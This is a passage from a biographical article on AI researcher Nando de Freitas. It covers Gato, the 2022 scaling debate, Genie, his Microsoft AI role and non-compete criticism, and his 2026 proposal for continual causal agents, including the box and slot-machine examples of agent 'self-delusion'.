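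Gato's results on new tasks were mixed. The group held back four tasks, then gave a 364-million-parameter version a limited number of demonstrations of each. Earlier training on all the other data helped most on two of them, balancing a pole and a simulated assembly task. On a navigation task, training on similar environments was enough by itself. On the Atari game Boxing, a network with no earlier training seemed to do best. The most impressive result came from the real robot arm, where earlier training had covered only stacking red blocks on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, Gato succeeded 60 per cent of the time, compared with 0.5 per cent for a network trained from scratch on the same demonstrations.

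In all these cases the group had to retrain the network on the new task. Giving it a demonstration to continue made no significant difference in early tests, probably because Gato could take in only 1,024 tokens at once and one image can use more than a hundred of them.

De Freitas is the last of Gato's 20 authors and one of three credited with equal senior contributions. According to the paper, Reed developed the concept and the first prototype and led the project, while De Freitas "oversaw the project from its inception".

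### The posts of May 2022

On 13 May 2022 the journalist Tristan Greene responded to Gato in The Next Web article *DeepMind's astounding new 'Gato' AI*. According to the full headline, the system made him fear that humans would "never" achieve AGI, but in the article he declined to say never and thought it wouldn't happen in our lifetimes. He compared Gato to a games console that stores 600 games, and objected that neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had built a system that could learn new things without training.

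De Freitas answered on Twitter the next day. His thread, reproduced in The Next Web's *DeepMind researcher claims new Gato AI could lead to AGI*, begins, "My opinion: It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" He then wrote that models still had to become bigger, safer, more efficient with computation and faster at producing output. They also needed smarter memory, more kinds of data, "INNOVATIVE DATA", and learning both online (from fresh experience) and offline (from stored records).

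"Solving these scaling challenges is what will deliver AGI", he continued. He named S4, a network design that offered greater memory, as an example of useful research. He said philosophy about symbols was not needed, because large networks could easily create and manipulate them. He closed by agreeing with Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and with Rich Sutton, who argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods using more computation tend to beat methods built on human knowledge. De Freitas called the lesson sweet and said he had learned it from Geoffrey Hinton a decade earlier.

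Many reports overstated the claim. The Independent reported in its headline that DeepMind said it was on the verge of human-level AI, although de Freitas had labelled the thread as his own opinion and given no date. When the researcher Alex Dimakis asked how far Gato was from passing a real Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, de Freitas replied "Far still", according to Cuthbertson. He also called safety "probably the biggest challenge we face" and said the lack of diversity worried him a lot.

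Two of his co-authors were more cautious. In MIT Technology Review's *The hype around DeepMind’s new AI model*, Jackie Kay compared predicting AGI to predicting the stock market. Reed said that most people in machine learning would avoid the question, and that he hoped "we get there someday".

### Objections

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The New Science of Alt Intelligence*, called de Freitas's position "Scaling-Uber-Alles". He admitted that the name was not entirely fair, since de Freitas knew that making models bigger would not be enough. Marcus's main complaint was that Gato was brilliant at some moments and completely uncomprehending at others, and that DALL-E 2, an image generator, could not reliably draw a red cube on top of a blue one. He thought that decades of such mistakes pointed to something missing from the whole approach, and that researchers should look for it in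 human reasoning and language. He also took the cubes as evidence against the claim about symbols. Murray Shanahan, a colleague of de Freitas at DeepMind, likewise saw very little in Gato to suggest that scaling alone would reach human-level generalisation.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on 17 May. The Decoder's *General AI through scaling* reports that he considered scaling necessary but not sufficient. In his view, machines still could not learn how the world works by watching it, as babies do, or break a complex task into smaller ones and plan them. He thought nobody knew how many new concepts this would take or could predict when human-level AI would arrive as a result.

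De Freitas and LeCun agreed that size was not enough but differed over what else was needed. De Freitas's list is mostly engineering, and each item improves something that already existed in 2022. LeCun thought whole ideas were missing. Jacob Andreas of MIT argued more specifically, in the MIT Technology Review article, that a larger model still wouldn't have "lifelong learning", the ability to learn something once and use all its implications in later decisions. Gato's results on new tasks support Andreas's point, at least for Gato.

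Greene wrote in The Next Web that nothing in the thread had changed his opinion. Undark's *The Long Uncertain Road to Artificial General Intelligence* (June 2022) gave de Freitas more credit, noting that he and his colleagues expected to need new algorithms and architectures. De Freitas doesn't seem to have answered his main critic, Marcus, who wrote later in 2022 in *What Game Over for the Latest Paradigm* that de Freitas "never replied". By then Marcus had three more reasons for doubt: data might run out, computing power might run out, and performance on some tasks might not improve with scale. His example of the last was understanding that "I wore gloves" can be a way of denying having left fingerprints. The best model got 80.6 per cent on a test of such remarks.

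### Scale since 2022

More than three and a half years after his first reply, Marcus declared in *“Scale Is All You Need” is dead* that events had proved him right. He was arguing against the idea that scaling up large language models would be enough for general intelligence.

De Freitas's slogan comes close to that idea, but he had also asked for efficiency, better memory and research on new network designs. If size alone is not enough, that counts against his claim that "it's all about scale now", but much less against the list of improvements he asked for.

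Later generalist agents have changed part of Gato's training method. *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still describes Gato as the agent trained on the most diverse set of decision-making tasks, but notes that training such systems from scratch takes a great deal of computation. Researchers have therefore begun to build on models that already handle language and images. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) does this for robot control, games and computer interfaces, and reports better results than other generalist agents on many tests. When trained on examples alone, this agent lacked varied data and was rarely robust to mistakes, which fits de Freitas's call for "INNOVATIVE DATA".

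### Images, sound and Genie

De Freitas also led the DeepMind team that worked on tools for generating audio and images. In his last year at the company, he co-authored the paper on Genie, a program that turns a single picture into a simple playable game.

Reed and colleagues had noted in the Gato paper that the internet has plenty of text but no comparable supply of recorded actions. It does have many videos of people playing games, but these don't show which buttons the players pressed. To address this, *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to work out the missing actions from 30,000 hours of such videos, all of two-dimensional platform games.

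One part of the network takes the frames so far and the next frame, and summarizes the change between them as one of only eight codes. A second part predicts the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. Because the second part doesn't receive the next frame itself, the code has to carry the most important change, such as the character jumping or moving right. No one specifies what any code means.

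A third and much larger part learns to predict the next frame from the earlier frames and a code. To play, a person supplies a starting image and picks a code, and Genie generates the next frame. The player has to learn what each code does by trying it, as with the buttons on an unfamiliar controller, but Bruce and colleagues found that each code's effect stayed consistent from one image to another. The starting image could be a photograph or a hand-drawn sketch, although the training videos contained only games.

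Genie has about 11 billion parameters, nine times as many as Gato, and smaller versions improved steadily with size. It learned from clips at a resolution of 160 × 90 pixels, in sequences of 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds. It learned by watching, though it was far from the understanding of the world that LeCun had called for. The group also used the codes to imitate behaviour in videos of a simulated environment that Genie had not trained on, and hoped this would eventually provide unlimited data for generalist agents.

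De Freitas is third from last among Genie's 25 authors and is not one of the six listed as equal contributors. According to *From Masks to Worlds* (2025), DeepMind's Genie 2 extended the method to larger, roughly three-dimensional spaces in 2024, and its Genie 3 produced worlds from text in 2025, at 24 frames a second and with several minutes of coherent play. De Freitas was at Microsoft by the time Genie 3 appeared.

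## Microsoft AI and his recent views, 2024–2026

De Freitas left DeepMind for Microsoft AI in September 2024 and became a vice president there. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, had been running the division since that March.

In a Microsoft AI interview dated 29 January 2025, de Freitas describes himself as a member of the multimodal team, which works on models that handle several kinds of data. He divides its work into perception, such as understanding what an image is about, and generation, which could mean producing "a fully interactive movie or game". Genie had been a first step towards this kind of generation. He sees his job as supporting the engineers and researchers in his group, and he still makes time to code and read papers.

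Some press reports overstated his role. In April 2025, TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* said he led AI at Microsoft, which is closer to Suleyman's role. Suleyman was still chief executive of Microsoft AI on 1 December 2026, according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). De Freitas was still a vice president in June 2026, but his exact position since then is unclear. Microsoft formed a superintelligence team in November 2025, and Ali Farhadi was leading it by August 2026. It is unclear whether de Freitas belongs to that team or whom he reports to.

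### The hires from Haiper

In March 2025 Microsoft AI hired Ziyu Wang and Yishu Miao, the two founders of Haiper, a London company whose product turned written prompts into short videos. Wang, a former student of de Freitas, was lead author on the papers on random embeddings and dueling networks. Both founders had worked at DeepMind before starting Haiper in 2021. According to Sifted's *Microsoft scoops up talent from AI video startup Haiper* (2025), they and Edward Hayes, a machine learning researcher from the company, were to report to de Freitas.

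Haiper had raised $13.8 million a year earlier, and Miao had said then that it wanted to build an AGI with "full perceptual abilities". It closed its consumer business in February 2025. Sifted compared the hiring to Microsoft's recruitment of much of the staff of Inflection AI, Suleyman's previous company, in 2024. In this case Microsoft took only three people, and about 20 stayed behind. (Sifted's source said they were moving to a "B2C" model, meaning sales to consumers. That is odd for a company that had just closed its consumer business, and may be a slip for B2B.)

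Microsoft AI has since released its own models, including the speech generator MAI-Voice-1 in August 2025 and the image generator MAI-Image-1 that October. Both are in the multimodal team's field, but that alone does not show that de Freitas was responsible for either.

### Notice periods and non-competes

On 26 March 2025, six days after Sifted's report, de Freitas posted a message to DeepMind's staff on X. He congratulated them on their new models, then wrote that every week one of them contacted him "in despair" to ask how to escape their notice periods and non-compete clauses, which temporarily bar people from working for a rival after they leave. Some asked him for a job because their manager had told them this was the way to get promoted. He advised them not to sign such contracts, which he called an "abuse of power", and added, "No American corporation should have that much power,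 especially in Europe."

The post drew wide coverage in April, after Business Insider reported that some senior researchers faced a year of paid leave before they could start a new job elsewhere. One former employee asked who would want to hire somebody a year ahead, since a year is "forever in AI". heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* reported that some staff were thinking of leaving Britain for the United States. TechSpot explained that California bans non-competes, while British courts enforced them if they were reasonable and protected a legitimate business interest.

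Google replied that its contracts were "in line with market standard" and, according to Storyboard18's *Google reportedly paying UK AI staff to do nothing*, maintained that they served a legitimate purpose. This did not fully address the criticism, because a standard contract can still give the employer too much power. De Freitas also had an interest in the matter, since he was recruiting for a competitor, also an American corporation, and shorter waits at DeepMind would have made that easier. His post is good evidence that some DeepMind staff wanted to leave and felt trapped, but it does not show how many.

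Eighteen months later, in September 2026, Inherent Labs, a startup founded by former DeepMind staff, published an open letter from 20 founders opposing non-competes, long notice periods and gardening leave, during which an employee is paid but does not work. *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*, a Ukrainian report by Сизов (2026), describes the letter. On 9 October the prime minister, Andy Burnham, promised legislation. He said some companies had gone "too far" with such restrictions, according to James (2026) in *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*.

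It is uncertain how far the law will go. Tech.eu's *UK to ban non-compete clauses, marking boon for startup and scaleups* (2026) called it a ban, but the law firm Littler wrote only of restrictions in *UK Government Promises Reform of Non-Compete Clauses*. Ingham (2026) reported in *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely* that finance and consulting lobbies asked for reform instead of abolition. Later in October, the government's Budget gave employers little clarity, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

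Even a complete ban on non-competes might not help the people who wrote to de Freitas. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, argued that firms would use more gardening leave instead. A long notice period spent at home keeps a researcher out of the field just as well as a non-compete. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said the government will look at long notice periods too.

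### One stream of interaction

In June 2026 de Freitas published an essay on what he calls "continual interactive causal agents". He thinks the field is stuck because of how developers train models, not because of network architecture.

According to the one-sentence summary in Backlist's *AI training is stuck in a Frankenstein multi-stage local minimum*, continual interaction and causal training should replace all the stages developers now use to build a large model. In pretraining, the model learns to predict an enormous collection of text and other data. In post-training, developers tune it on good answers and on people's preferences. Reinforcement learning rewards it for solving problems. Finally, engineers add scaffolding, the software that lets the model search the web or run code. A local minimum is a point where every small change makes things worse, although something better exists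 further away. The criticism could therefore be right even while staged training keeps producing better models.

De Freitas proposes that an agent keep learning from a single stream of everything it observes and does. Gato also used one sequence for everything, but it learned from recordings and did not keep learning as it acted.

The "causal" part concerns a mistake an agent can make when its own actions are in the stream. De Freitas had worked on this almost five years earlier with 18 colleagues at DeepMind. Their paper, *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021), called the mistake a "self-delusion" and explained it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog.

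An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A program learns from records of the expert's choices, but the records don't include what the expert knew. In every record, the opened box contains the prize, so the program learns, correctly, that whenever the expert opens box 1, the prize is in box 1.

Now the program has to choose for itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks box 1 at random. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, as it would have for box 2. The correct probability is 50 per cent, because a random guess, unlike the expert's informed choice, is not evidence of where the prize is.

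### What causality adds

The correction is a small change to Bayes' rule. Let θ be the hidden fact (where the prize is), a the action and o what the agent then observes. Someone watching the expert should use

p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) p(a | θ) p(o | θ, a).

The middle factor, p(a | θ), measures how likely the expert would be to take this action if θ were true. An agent that chose the action itself, without knowing θ, should drop that factor:

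p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) p(o | θ, a).

The notation do(a), from the study of causality, marks an action that the agent imposed. The agent still learns from what happens after its action, but not from having taken it.

Ortega and colleagues also showed how the mistake builds up over time, using a game with five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose a program trained on the expert's play tries machine 3 and loses. The formulas give these probabilities that machine 3 is the best:

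| Treatment of the program's own choice | Before playing | After choosing machine 3 | After losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as evidence | 20% | 60% | 33% |
| Not counted | 20% | 20% | 8% |

In the first row, the program loses but still gives machine 3 a higher probability than it did at the start. Choosing the machine multiplies its odds against any other machine by six (0.6/0.1), and losing divides them by only three (0.75/0.25), so each loss doubles the odds.

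Ortega and colleagues printed three runs of 20 rounds for each method. In one run with the mistake, the program played machine 3 in 19 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. In another, it also settled on a wrong machine, and in the third it found the right one. With the correction, the program was mostly playing machine 1 by the end of all three runs. Six short runs can only illustrate the pattern, but the arithmetic explains it.

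The same thing can happen in conversation. The paper opens with an imagined fast-food assistant that tells a customer there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer corrects it, saying there are tacos, but when the customer asks again, the assistant goes back to cheeseburgers. A language model learns from text by people who usually had some reason for what they wrote, so it may treat its own earlier sentence as a report from someone who had seen the menu. Ortega and colleagues warned that adding a model's output to its later training data would reinforce such errors.

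They also acknowledged that the agent's own choices make little difference to its conclusions when the observations reveal the hidden fact. A screenshot usually shows which game is being played, for instance, so this error was probably minor for much of what Gato did. The error matters most when the situation is ambiguous and the agent can't collect more information.

### Why recordings are not enough

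One remedy in the 2021 paper needs an expert present during training. The program picks box 1. The expert, who knows the prize is in box 2, reveals that box 2 is the right choice, and training penalises the program for giving it too low a probability. The program still opens box 1 and finds the frog. Over many rounds, it learns both what the expert would do and how reliable its own guesses are.

This doesn't work with recordings alone. Suppose the recorded expert opened box 2 and the program picks box 1. The recording doesn't show what was in box 1. Switching to a recording in which the expert opened box 1 doesn't help, because that recording ends with a prize and the program would learn the delusion again. More data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem, which Ortega and colleagues left open.

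This is a good argument for the interactive part of de Freitas's proposal, because an agent that acts and sees the results gets the information that recordings lack. It is a weaker argument for abandoning the separate training stages. Ortega and colleagues noted that reinforcement learning ordinarily avoids the mistake, because it treats actions as choices made from outside the model of the world, and developers already include a stage of reinforcement learning in training. How much a single causal stream would add depends on how well that stage corrects what the model learned in pretraining, and the 2021 paper has no experiments on that.

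A single stream also has to record who produced each item, because the same word in a conversation can be evidence from the user or a choice by the model. Ortega and colleagues recommended treating these as two different symbols. Three yes-or-no items then have 4³ = 64 possible histories instead of 2³ = 8, and the model has to learn how to respond to each.

Pedro Ortega worked out a mathematical version of such a stream three months before the essay. De Freitas is not an author of that report, and the two proposals may differ in detail. In Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, the agent and the world take turns writing into one sequence, and a rule called the gate decides whose turn it is. The agent considers every computer program that might be generating the whole sequence and gives shorter programs more weight at the start. After t turns, the weight of program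 p is

w(p | history) ∝ w(p) × ν_p(o₁ | a₁) × … × ν_p(o_t | everything before it, including a_t),

where ν_p is the probability that program p assigns to each observation. The agent's actions appear only as conditions and never as factors of their own, which is the same correction as in the slot machine game. To act, the agent picks a program at random according to these weights and does what that program would do next.

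Ortega proved that an agent of this kind can learn to imitate any behaviour a computer could produce, with only a finite number of large errors, provided that it sometimes observes the right continuation. No real computer could run the method exactly, because doing so requires considering infinitely many programs. The theorem shows that learning from one causal stream is possible in principle, but not whether it would require fewer resources or be better than training in stages.

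The essay also differs in emphasis from de Freitas's May 2022 posts, which were mainly about scale. By 2026 he saw the training process as the main obstacle, although his 2022 list already included learning from fresh experience. The change brings him closer to Jacob Andreas, a critic who objected in 2022 that larger models would still lack lifelong learning.

The essay seems to have drawn little published response, and there has been no detailed rebuttal like those Marcus and LeCun gave in 2022. One foreseeable practical objection is that developers can test a finished model before release, but an agent that never stops learning may change after the test.

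### Safety, regulation and the purpose of AI

Since 2024, de Freitas has said much less in public about safety than about how to build AI. He explained what he thinks AI is for most fully in the January 2025 interview. He calls it the most transformative thing people have experienced since language, and says that "if harnessed well" it could help everyone live a healthier and more meaningful life. He still believes, as he did when he was a student, that understanding intelligence and using it wisely is the most important thing to do. He tells people starting their careers that they too are responsible for the future of humanity and the planet.

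This was a friendly staff profile on his employer's website, and nobody asked him about risks or government policy. It contains nothing as direct as his 2022 warning about safety, but that may reflect the questions more than a change of mind.

Suleyman has been much more specific. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he called for the leading laboratories to coordinate on safety, including by disclosing to third parties how capable their models are. Two months later he said that companies should not build what they cannot align. There is no good evidence of whether de Freitas shares these positions.

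De Freitas has no well-documented position from these years on two of the main policy disputes: whether companies should publish their models' weights and how governments should regulate AI. His criticism of non-competes, which concerns AI companies' power over their own researchers, is the closest he has come to a policy demand.
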